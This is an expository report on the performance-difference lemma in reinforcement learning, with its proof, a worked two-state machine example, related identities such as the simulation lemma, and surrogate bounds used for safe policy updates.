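# The performance-difference lemma and safety guarantees for reinforcement-learning policies

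## Policies, values and what a guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. People use it to play games, control robots, cool data centres and fine-tune language models. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In each round of training, the current policy, called the old policy, produces some data, and an update replaces it with a new policy that looks better on those data.

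An updated policy is sometimes worse than the one it replaces. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) note in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that neural-network policies can collapse after bad updates, and give the example of an industrial robot arm that could damage itself or the plant, or injure people nearby, while it learns. Anyone running such a machine would want to know, before trying a new policy, how much worse it could be.

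Many answers to that question start from the performance-difference lemma, an exact formula for how much better or worse one policy does than another in the same environment. Kakade and Langford (2002) stated and proved it in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, though Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reinforcement Learning* that it was already implicit in several earlier analyses. Following the lemma takes a few definitions and some care with the words "safe" and "guarantee", which researchers use for rather different promises.

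### The environment and the policy

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state, a reward $r(s,a)$ for each action in each state, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, and a discount factor $0 \le \gamma < 1$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The designer decides what goes into the state, and can relax this restriction by including earlier events. For a conversational agent, Agarwal and colleagues put the transcript so far into the state and treat the next statement as the action.

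A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of the policy is a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The agent starts in a state drawn from $\mu$, picks an action, collects the reward, moves to the next state and repeats. A policy could instead depend on the whole history of the run. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this doesn't help if the only aim is to maximise expected reward, because a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is best from every starting state.

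The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$. It is often easier to think of rewards as keeping their full value while the run ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, which gives the same expected total. The average run then lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at $\gamma=0.9$, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. The bounds built on the lemma typically contain the effective horizon, often squared, so the choice of $\gamma$ can determine whether a guarantee is tight enough to be useful.

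### Value, advantage and visitation

The value of a policy from a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent starts there and follows the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;\pi,\ s_0=s\Big].$$

The expectation is over the randomness of both the policy and the environment. Averaging over starting states gives a single score for the policy, $V^{\pi}(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}[V^{\pi}(s)]$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

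The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same sum with the first action fixed. The agent takes $a$ once, whatever the policy would have done, and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V^{\pi}(s')\big].$$

Subtracting the state's value leaves the advantage,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s),$$

which measures how much better it is to take $a$ once and then follow the policy than to follow the policy from the start. If the agent draws its actions from $\pi$ itself, the advantages average to zero in every state, because a policy is neither better nor worse than itself.

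An advantage measures the effect of departing from the old policy only once and then following it again, so the old policy can recover from any harm the departure caused. A new policy departs at every opportunity, and the old policy never resumes to correct the results. Much of the difficulty in predicting the effect of an update comes from this difference.

The last ingredient is a record of where a policy spends its time. The visitation distribution

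$$d^{\pi}_{\mu}(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s\mid\pi,\mu)$$

is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares sum to one. If runs end at random with probability $1-\gamma$ per step, it is also the distribution of the state in which a run ends. Kakade and Langford use this to draw samples from it: follow the policy, and at each step stop and keep the current state with probability $1-\gamma$. A policy's score is then the effective horizon times its average reward under this distribution:

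$$V^{\pi}(\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}_{\mu},\,a\sim\pi}\big[r(s,a)\big].$$

In the original paper, Kakade and Langford multiply all values by $1-\gamma$, so that a value never exceeds the largest single reward. This report uses unnormalised values, as do Agarwal and colleagues, Achiam and colleagues, and recent work such as *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026). The lemma looks the same in both conventions because the extra factor multiplies both sides, but the values differ by a factor of 100 at $\gamma=0.99$.

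### A two-state example

An environment with two states, A and B, is enough to show most of what can go right and wrong. The discount factor is 0.9, and every run starts in A. One can think of A as a machine in working order and B as the same machine worn out. In A, the agent can play "slow", which gives a reward of 1 and keeps it in A, or "fast", which gives a reward of 2 and leads to B. In B, it can play "repair", which gives a reward of 0 and leads back to A, or "push", which gives a reward of −1 and keeps it in B. The old policy is the cautious one, which plays "slow" in A and "repair" in B.

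Its values take two lines. From A it collects 1 for ever, so $V(A)=1/(1-0.9)=10$. From B it collects nothing for one step and is then back in A, so $V(B)=0+0.9\times 10=9$. The action values and advantages follow:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | slow | 1 | A | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 0 |
| A | fast | 2 | B | 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1 | +0.1 |
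| B | repair | 0 | A | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| B | push | −1 | B | −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 | −1.9 |

So fast is slightly better than slow, provided that the old policy takes over again afterwards and makes the repair. Push is a bad choice. But the old policy starts in A and never leaves it, so its visitation distribution puts all its weight on A. Its data include no visits to B, so the agent can't learn the −1.9 from them. It would need knowledge of the environment or a way to start runs in B. Kakade and Langford assume something like the latter, a "restart distribution" that places the agent in states the designer chooses.

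The rewards run from −1 to 2 and the effective horizon is 10, so every policy has a value between −10 and 20. The old policy has a value of 10, so an update can lower it by at most 20. A theorem that limits the loss to 20 is therefore true of every new policy. Such a bound is vacuous because it rules nothing out. Vacuous bounds are common in this subject, and readers can't tell them from useful ones without putting in the numbers.

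### How far apart two policies are

If the new policy barely differs from the old one, the old data should say a lot about it. Turning this into a bound requires a measure of difference between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over actions. Total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference,

$$D_{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_{a}|p(a)-q(a)|,$$

and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to the same event. (Some authors leave out the half, so their distances run up to 2.)

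The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions agree and has no upper limit. It is not symmetric either, and it is infinite if $p$ gives any probability to an action that $q$ never takes. Total variation is the quantity that turns up naturally in proofs about policies, while the practical algorithms that Achiam and colleagues analyse limit KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

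$$D_{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The name is a little unfair, since the explicit form is due to Csiszár and Kullback in 1967, according to *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of $L_1$ balls* (Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich, 2012).

A new policy that plays fast in A one time in ten and slow otherwise has a total variation distance of 0.1 from the old policy in A. The KL divergence of old from new is $\log(1/0.9)$, about 0.105, so Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance by 0.23, more than double its actual value. The KL divergence of new from old is infinite, because the old policy never plays fast. If both policies give every action some probability, the divergence is finite, but Pinsker's bound is still loose. Once the divergence reaches 2, the bound reaches 1 and tells us nothing, since total variation distance never exceeds 1. For that range, *Outlier-robust Mean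 Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-D_{KL}}}$. At a divergence of 2 it gives a bound of 0.93, which is still weak.

### Three different promises

Kakade and Langford begin their analysis by asking whether there is some performance measure that improves at every step. The most attractive guarantee of this kind is that the new policy is no worse than the old one, $V^{\text{new}}(\mu)\ge V^{\text{old}}(\mu)$. If this holds at every update, training improves monotonically. Part of the literature calls this safety. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016), for instance, calls a policy safe if it is guaranteed to perform better than a baseline policy. This property is useful, but "safe" is an odd word for it, since the definition doesn't limit how harmful the baseline can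 be.

A weaker guarantee allows a loss of at most a stated $\zeta$: $V^{\text{new}}(\mu)\ge V^{\text{old}}(\mu)-\zeta$. Its usefulness depends on how small $\zeta$ is. Kakade and Langford quote a classical result of this type for the greedy update, which switches in every state to the action with the highest estimated value. If no estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the update loses at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ this bound is $18\varepsilon$, so in the two-state example an error of 0.5 in the estimates would allow a loss of 9 from a score of 10.

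Neither promise covers harm, except to the extent that the reward includes it. The remaining promise does, by keeping a safety cost separate from the reward and requiring the expected discounted sum of that cost to stay under a limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say this form is popular because it is convenient, as the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward and so the existing theory of values also applies to the cost.

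Achiam and colleagues make all three promises in one paper. They first derive an update that never lowers the expected reward and always keeps the cost within its limit. But its steps may be very small when the discount factor is close to 1, so the algorithm they propose for practical use takes larger ones. For that algorithm, they prove only that any drop in reward and any cost above the limit stay within stated bounds.

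These guarantees all concern averages over runs. Value is defined as an expectation and the lemma compares two expectations, so any bound derived from it, however tight, is also about expectations. A policy that scores 10 on every run has the same value as one that scores 0 on half its runs and 20 on the rest.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of how a limit on expected damage can still allow far more damage on individual runs. An agent chooses repeatedly between "left", which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and "right", which ends the run. If the only rule is that expected damage must not exceed $c$, the best policy that depends only on the current state goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$. For $c=5$, that probability is five in six and average damage is exactly 5, which meets the limit,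 but a third of the runs suffer more than 5 and about one in seven suffers more than 10. A policy that goes left five times and then right earns the same average reward and suffers exactly 5 every time. This policy has to remember past damage, so the result that policies can ignore history fails when the limit must hold on every run.

For a robot, even a single collision often matters, so the natural requirement is a small probability of collision. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train policies for a humanoid and a drone in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and stress that a limit on expected cumulative cost is not equivalent to this requirement. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states, counted without discounting. A limit of 0.01 expected visits per run therefore ensures that at least 99% of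 runs avoid unsafe states, while a limit of 5 gives no such assurance.

Some guarantees include a probability that is easy to misread. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) considers an agent that receives a fixed dataset and must return a policy that is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most $\zeta$ worse than the baseline. Here $\delta$ is the chance that the dataset was misleading, not the chance of a bad run, and the guarantee still covers only average performance. The proofs also need checking. Soft-SPIBB, a family of algorithms for this problem, was published as provably safe, and two later papers repeated the claim before *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) showed that it was wrong.

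## The identity and its proof

The advantages in the two-state table measure the effect of leaving the old policy once. The performance-difference lemma turns them into the effect of leaving it for good. For any two policies in the same environment,

$$V^{\text{new}}(\mu)-V^{\text{old}}(\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\text{new}}_{\mu},\;a\sim\pi^{\text{new}}}\big[A^{\text{old}}(s,a)\big].$$

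The right-hand side uses the old policy's advantages, evaluated at the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes there. Averaging these advantages by the share of discounted time the new policy spends in each state, then multiplying by the effective horizon, gives the exact change in performance. This holds however much the two policies differ, even if the new one takes actions that the old one never takes.

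Kakade's doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), gives the intuition. Suppose the agent follows the new policy at the first step and the old policy afterwards. By definition, the change in value is the average advantage of the first action. To switch fully to the new policy, the agent must also follow it at the second step, the third, and so on. Each additional step adds the advantage of one more action, taken in the state the new policy has reached by then.

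### The proof

Kakade and Langford prove the lemma in a few lines. In unnormalised values, with the expectation over runs of the new policy, they are:

$$\begin{aligned}
V^{\text{new}}(\mu)&=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]\\
&=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r_t+V^{\text{old}}(s_t)-V^{\text{old}}(s_t)\big)\Big]\\
&=V^{\text{old}}(\mu)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r_t+\gamma V^{\text{old}}(s_{t+1})-V^{\text{old}}(s_t)\big)\Big]\\
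&=V^{\text{old}}(\mu)+\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[A^{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\big]\\
&=V^{\text{old}}(\mu)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\text{new}}_{\mu},\,a\sim\pi^{\text{new}}}\big[A^{\text{old}}(s,a)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition of value. The second adds and subtracts the old policy's value at every step. The third takes the added value at step 0 out of the sum and pairs the added value at step $t+1$ with the reward at step $t$, with an extra factor of $\gamma$. The step-0 value averages to $V^{\text{old}}(\mu)$. The bracket holds the reward plus the discounted old value of the next state, minus the old value of the current state. Averaging this over the next state gives the old policy's advantage, as shown in the fourth line. The last line uses the definition of the visitation distribution to group the sum by state instead of by time.

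Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because nearly everything in it cancels. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) makes the cancellation easier to check by stopping the sum at a finite step $m$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[A^{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[r_t]-V^{\text{old}}(\mu)+\gamma^{m+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{old}}(s_{m+1})\big].$$

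All the old values between the first and the last cancel. The final term is the discounted old value of the state where the sum stops. If rewards are bounded and $\gamma<1$, the old values are bounded too, so this term goes to zero as $m$ grows and the lemma follows.

*Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) proves the identity recursively. The gap between the two policies from the current state equals the average advantage of the new policy's next action, plus $\gamma$ times the gap from the next state. Applying this rule repeatedly to the last term produces the same sum.

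The leading factor in the lemma varies between sources. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning*, for instance, leave $1-\gamma$ out of the visitation distribution, so their version has no $1/(1-\gamma)$. They also write the average advantage in a state as $\sum_a(\pi^{\text{new}}(a\mid s)-\pi^{\text{old}}(a\mid s))\,Q^{\text{old}}(s,a)$, which is equivalent because the old policy's advantages average to zero under that policy.

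### A check on the two-state example

Let the new policy play fast in A and push in B. It starts in A, wears the machine out at once and stays in B for ever. The first step carries a share $1-\gamma=0.1$ of discounted time, so the new policy spends 0.1 of its time in A and 0.9 in B. The old policy's advantages are +0.1 for fast and −1.9 for push. The lemma gives

$$10\times(0.1\times0.1-0.9\times1.9)=-17.$$

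Computing the change directly gives the same result. From B, the new policy collects −1 at every step, for a discounted return of −10. From A, it collects 2 and moves to B, for a return of $2+0.9\times(-10)=-7$. The old policy's return was 10, so the change is −17.

Kakade's argument switches from the old policy to the new one a step at a time, which shows where the loss comes from. An agent that follows the old policy throughout scores 10. If it follows the new policy for one step and then returns to the old one, it scores 10.1. With two steps of the new policy the score drops to 8.39, with three it drops to 6.85, and it keeps falling towards −7 as more are added. The first new-policy step is the only one that raises the score, and the only one taken in a state the old policy visits.

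A policy that plays fast in A but repairs in B does better. It alternates between the two states and spends $1/1.9$, or 0.526, of its discounted time in A. Its only nonzero advantage is the +0.1 for playing fast in A, so the lemma gives a gain of $10\times0.526\times0.1=0.53$. This is the best policy in the example, with a value of 10.53.

### Finite runs and exchanged roles

Many tasks stop after a fixed number of steps $T$ and need no discounting. Sun sets this version as an exercise, and Kakade proves it:

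$$V^{\text{new}}_0(\mu)-V^{\text{old}}_0(\mu)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[A^{\text{old}}_t(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The proof is the same, except that the leftover term is exactly zero because no reward follows the last step. The advantages now depend on the time as well as the state. In the two-state machine without discounting, fast has an advantage over slow of 1 at the last step, because no repair follows, and 0 at every earlier step.

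The lemma holds for any pair of policies, so one can also swap them:

$$V^{\text{new}}(\mu)-V^{\text{old}}(\mu)=-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\text{old}}_{\mu},\;a\sim\pi^{\text{old}}}\big[A^{\text{new}}(s,a)\big].$$

This form still requires knowing how the new policy performs, because the states come from the old policy but the advantages belong to the new one. In the example, the new policy, which plays fast and push, has a value of −7 in A. Playing slow once and then returning to the new policy is worth $1+0.9\times(-7)=-5.3$, an advantage of 1.7. The old policy spends all its time in A, so the change is again $-10\times1.7=-17$. Calculating the 1.7 requires knowing what happens in B under the new policy.

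The exchange is useful in imitation learning, where a learner tries to copy an expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) expresses how much the expert outperforms the learner in terms of the expert's action values, averaged over the states the learner visits. This form suits a setting where the learner can run its own policy and ask the expert what to do in each state it reaches. These states depend on the policy being learned, so Viano and colleagues learn it one time step at a time. The distribution of states at step $h$ depends only on the choices at earlier steps, so it is already fixed when the learner chooses its actions for step $h$.

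### Where the lemma came from

The lemma has at least two histories, one in machine learning and one in operations research and control. Viano and colleagues cite Howard (1960) for it alongside Kakade and Langford. Howard's book introduced policy iteration, an algorithm that alternates between computing a policy's values and switching to the action with the highest action value in every state. Proving that this works requires comparing a policy with its successor, and the lemma provides that comparison.

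Operations researchers call their version the performance difference formula. Cao (2009), in *Stochastic learning and optimization*, writes it for the undiscounted long-run average reward and replaces the value function with a "performance potential", which measures how much a state contributes to future reward above the long-run average. Cao proposes starting work on any optimisation problem by deriving such a formula. *Bias Optimality for Multichain Markov Decision Processes* presents policy iteration as a natural consequence of the formula and uses an extension of it to explain Veinott's results from 1966 and 1969. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) applies a discounted version. Its account of the formula's origin credits the theory to Cao and does not mention a lemma by Kakade and Langford.

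Cao's argument for policy iteration shows how an exact formula can be useful even when one of its terms is unknown. Computing the exact difference requires the new policy's state distribution and the old policy's potentials, so it saves no work over evaluating both policies. But the state distribution is never negative, so if the new policy's average advantage is at least zero in every state, the difference is at least zero whatever the distribution. A new policy that takes the old policy's best action in every state meets this condition.

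The lemma appears in the sixth of the 2002 paper's seven sections, introduced with the words "The following lemma is useful". It has no name there, although its label in the LaTeX source is "performance_difference". Kakade and Langford use it to assess the policy that their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, returns, and again in the appendix to prove that each update improves the policy. In his thesis a year later, Kakade titles it "Performance difference", adds the finite-horizon form and calls it a "key lemma" for three chapters.

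The thesis also explains what the lemma was for. Most earlier performance bounds depended on the largest error in any state, and a program can't estimate a maximum over a huge state space from samples. It can estimate an average over states much more easily, if it can sample from the right distribution. So the 2002 paper's main contribution was probably using the identity to analyse algorithms that learn from samples, since the older literature already had the identity in some form.

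The lemma also implies the older style of bound. An average can't exceed a maximum, so no policy beats the old one by more than the effective horizon times the old policy's largest advantage. In the example, that advantage is 0.1, so the limit is 1, while the best policy gains 0.53.

### Three formulas that look similar

| Formula | What it compares | Whose states it averages over |
|---|---|---|
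| Performance-difference lemma | two policies in one environment | the new policy's |
| Policy gradient theorem | a policy and an infinitesimal change to it | the old policy's |
| Simulation lemma | one policy in two environments | the policy's, in the second environment |
| Predicted and achieved value | an estimate and a policy's true value | the policy's |

The policy gradient theorem gives the rate at which value changes with the policy's parameters. Cao writes this formula and the performance-difference identity one after the other, and they differ only in the state distribution. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) does the same for runs of fixed length. The derivative uses the old policy's state distribution because an infinitesimal change in the policy hardly alters which states the agent visits.

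The example shows how much this matters. Let the agent follow the old policy, except that at each step, with probability $\alpha$, it takes the action of the policy that plays fast and push. After the first step, the chance of being in B is $\alpha$, whichever state came before. The agent therefore spends $0.9\alpha$ of its discounted time in B, and the lemma gives a change in value of

$$10\big[(1-0.9\alpha)\times0.1\alpha-0.9\alpha\times1.9\alpha\big]=\alpha-18\alpha^2.$$

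The derivative at $\alpha=0$ is +1 and comes entirely from the advantage of fast in A, the only state the old policy visits. Yet the mixture is worse than the old policy for every $\alpha$ above 1/18, and at $\alpha=1$ the loss is 17.

Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch", and they also worry about the opposite case. A gradient close to zero means the advantages are small on average in the states the current policy visits. But the best policy's lead over the current one depends on the advantages in the states the best policy visits, where they may be large. Gradient-based training can therefore stall far from the best policy.

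The other two formulas come from the same proof as the lemma. Nothing in the telescoping argument required $V^{\text{old}}$ to be the value of a policy. Liu, Li and Wei (2025), in *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation*, state the general version for a finite set of states. For any function $f$ that assigns a number to each state,

$$V^{\pi}(\mu)-f(\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}_{\mu},\,a\sim\pi,\,s'\sim P}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma f(s')-f(s)\big],$$

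where $f(\mu)$ is the average of $f$ over starting states. If $f$ is the old policy's value, this is the performance-difference lemma.

If $f$ is instead the value of the same policy in another environment, the result is the simulation lemma. It has this name because people use it to ask how far they can trust a simulator or a learned model. Let the policy $\pi$ have value $V$ in an environment with rewards $r$ and transition probabilities $P$, and value $\tilde V$ in one with $\tilde r$ and $\tilde P$. Then

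$$\tilde V(\mu)-V(\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\tilde d}\Big[\tilde r(s,a)-r(s,a)+\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tilde P}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}[V(s')]\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde d$ is the distribution of states and actions that $\pi$ produces in the second environment.

Suppose that slow running, which never wore the machine out before, now does so one time in ten. Before this change, A is worth 10 and B is worth 9 under the cautious old policy, so each slow step in A now loses $0.9\times0.1\times1=0.09$ in expected future value. Under the new conditions, the policy spends 0.917 of its discounted time in A. The total change is therefore $-10\times0.917\times0.09=-0.83$. Solving for the new value directly gives the same fall, from 10 to 9.17.

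*Approximate Planning* turns the simulation lemma into a bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two values differ by at most $D/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $D$ is the largest error in any reward or in any row of transition probabilities, with a row's error measured as the sum of absolute differences. The bound applies to the cautious policy, which collects only rewards of 0 and 1. The change to the machine gives $D=0.2$ and a bound of 20, which is vacuous because the policy's value must lie between 0 and 10. The exact identity gave 0.83. The bound is so loose because it assumes the worst error in every state and the largest possible difference in value between next states, whereas the values of A and B differ by only 1.

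Finally, $f$ can be a learning algorithm's estimate. The formula then expresses the gap between the value the algorithm predicts and the value its policy achieves as a sum of one-step prediction errors along the policy's path. Jamieson's university lecture *Bellman Rank* calls this a "telescoping identity (not the PDL)", since the performance-difference lemma compares two true values. Suppose an algorithm estimates the value of both A and B at 20, which would be correct if a reward of 2 continued forever. The best choices by that estimate are fast and repair, which achieve 10.53. The one-step error is zero in A, because $2+0.9\times20=20$, and an overestimate of 2 in B. The policy spends 0.474 of its time in B, so the errors there add up to $10\times0.474\times2\approx9.47$, which is the whole gap.

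Jamieson uses the identity to find good policies. If an algorithm's estimate of the best achievable value is at least as high as the true one, its policy falls short of the best by no more than the sum of these errors. The errors all occur in states the policy visits, so the algorithm can measure them by running the policy.

### What the proof assumes

The fourth line of the proof replaces the average next-state value with an advantage. That step requires the transition probabilities to be the same under the new policy as under the old one. When slow running began to wear out the machine, the policy stayed the same, so its advantages still averaged to zero in every state. The performance-difference lemma alone would therefore give a change of zero, but the true change was −0.83. If the policy and the environment both change, the total change is the lemma's term plus a simulation term.

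The lemma also requires the reward to stay the same. Suppose the reward for fast drops from 2 to 1.5 when the fast-and-repair policy takes over. The advantages under the old reward give a gain of 0.53, but the new policy's value is 7.89, a loss of 2.11 against the old policy's 10. The advantages leave out the effective horizon times the average change in reward under the new policy, which is $10\times0.526\times(-0.5)=-2.63$. The same arithmetic applies when the reward was wrong from the start. The lemma then gives the exact change in the recorded reward, which may have little to do with the change in what people wanted.

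The identity can fail when rewards are unbounded. Suppose a deposit pays $\gamma^{-n}$ if the agent withdraws it at step $n$, so its discounted value is always 1. The old policy withdraws whenever it can and scores 1, while the new policy always waits and scores 0. Waiting one step before withdrawing doesn't change the discounted return, so every advantage along the new policy's path is zero and the formula gives a change of 0 instead of $-1$. The leftover term in the finite sum, which must vanish in the limit for the identity to hold, equals 1 however long the sum runs. With $\gamma=1$ and runs that never end, the values may be infinite, and one has to use the finite-horizon form or Cao's long-run average.

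The hardest premise to check in practice is that the state describes everything relevant. Suppose the operator can't see whether the machine is worn and can choose only "gentle" or "hard". Gentle means slow running in A and repair in B, and hard means fast running in A and push in B. The old policy is always gentle, so the machine is always in A, and the data contain a single observation, with value 10. Playing hard once from there has an advantage of 0.1. If the observation is treated as the state, a policy that always plays hard spends all its time in that one "state", and the formula predicts a gain of $10\times0.1=1$. The true change is −17, because the observation that always came from a working machine under the old policy nearly always comes from a worn one under the new policy.

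*Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) deals with this problem for players who act on an internal summary of what they have observed. Its performance difference contains an extra sum of the gaps between the value given the summary alone and the value given both the summary and the true state. The other remedy is to put the whole history of observations and actions into the state. A history with a hard step is then a different state from one without, so the −1.9 for pushing a worn machine reappears and the lemma gives −17 again. The old policy was always gentle, so it has never produced a history with a hard step.

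## Predicting the change from the old policy's data

The performance-difference lemma averages advantages over the states the new policy visits, and there is no record of those states until that policy runs. Running it to collect one would take the risk that the prediction was meant to assess. To use the exact formula, an algorithm that compares many candidate policies would also need a new estimate of the visitation distribution for each one. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) uses bounds for this reason.

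The old policy's data contain the states that the old policy visits. The standard approach is to compute the change as if the new policy would visit the same states, then work out how wrong the answer could be.

### The surrogate gain

Let $\bar A(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^{\text{new}}}[A^{\text{old}}(s,a)]$ be the new policy's average advantage in state $s$. The surrogate gain is

$$G=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\text{old}}_{\mu}}\big[\bar A(s)\big].$$

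It differs from the lemma only in using $d^{\text{old}}$ instead of $d^{\text{new}}$. Kakade and Langford call the average, without the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, the policy advantage.

The old policy's runs supply the states for this average, but the actions have to come from the new policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) reweights the recorded actions, multiplying the estimated value of each by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This fails if the old policy never takes an action that the new one favours. In the two-state example, the old policy never plays fast, so there are no recorded uses of it to reweight. The paper's alternative, which usually requires a simulator, is to return to a state the old policy visited, try an action there and then follow the old policy. For the machine, such a trial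 reveals the +0.1 for playing fast in A. The trial also passes through B, but the old policy makes the repair there, so it doesn't show what push would have done.

For the full switch to fast in A and push in B, the surrogate gain is $10\times0.1=+1$ because the old policy spends all its time in A, but the true change was −17.

The surrogate is nevertheless a sensible starting point, because it is accurate for small changes. Subtracting it from the lemma leaves

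$$V^{\text{new}}(\mu)-V^{\text{old}}(\mu)-G=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big(d^{\text{new}}_{\mu}(s)-d^{\text{old}}_{\mu}(s)\big)\,\bar A(s).$$

Each term of the sum is a product of two factors, both zero when the policies are the same. If the new policy differs from the old one by a small amount $\alpha$, both factors are of order $\alpha$, so the error is of order $\alpha^2$. The surrogate and the true change therefore have the same slope at the old policy. For the mixture of the old policy and the fast-and-push policy, the true change is $\alpha-18\alpha^2$ and the surrogate gain is exactly $\alpha$.

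*Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization* (2020) extends this into a full series in the distance between the policies, with the surrogate gain as the first-order term. Its convergence proof requires the summed absolute difference in action probabilities to stay below $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is 0.11 at $\gamma=0.9$, but for the full switch that difference is 2. As Schulman and colleagues point out, matching slopes guarantee that a small enough step in a direction that raises the surrogate will also raise the true value, but they don't establish how small the step has to be.

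### Running both policies side by side

Kakade and Langford bounded the error for mixtures, where the agent follows another policy with probability $\alpha$ at each step and the old policy otherwise. Schulman and colleagues extended the argument to any two policies whose total variation distance is at most $\alpha$ in every state. In both proofs, the old and new policies run side by side, and the bound depends on how long they keep choosing the same actions.

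The extension relies on coupling. If two distributions over actions have total variation distance $D$, they overlap by $1-D$. We can therefore draw one action from the overlap with probability $1-D$ and give it to both policies, and otherwise draw a separate action for each policy from what remains of its distribution. Each policy still takes actions with its original probabilities, but the two disagree with probability only $D$. The environment can also use the same randomness for both policies, so that the same action in the same state leads to the same next state.

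If both runs start in the same state, they stay identical until the policies first disagree. The probability that the policies agree through $t$ steps is at least $(1-\alpha)^t$, so the probability that the runs differ by time $t$ is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. Small differences add up, and for policies that disagree on 1% of actions, this bound reaches 63% after 100 steps.

While the runs are together, the average advantage $\bar A(s_t)$ is the same in both and contributes no error. Once they have parted, the proof assumes nothing about where either one is. The two values of $\bar A$ can then differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon=\max_s|\bar A(s)|$. Discounting and summing over time gives

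$$\begin{aligned}
\big|V^{\text{new}}(\mu)-V^{\text{old}}(\mu)-G\big|
&\le 2\varepsilon\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(1-(1-\alpha)^t\big)\\
&=2\varepsilon\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\Big)\\
&=\frac{2\varepsilon\gamma\alpha}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))}
\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon\gamma\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}.
\end{aligned}$$

The last inequality simplifies the denominator. This barely loosens the bound when $\alpha$ is much smaller than $1-\gamma$, but at $\alpha=1$ it multiplies the penalty by the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

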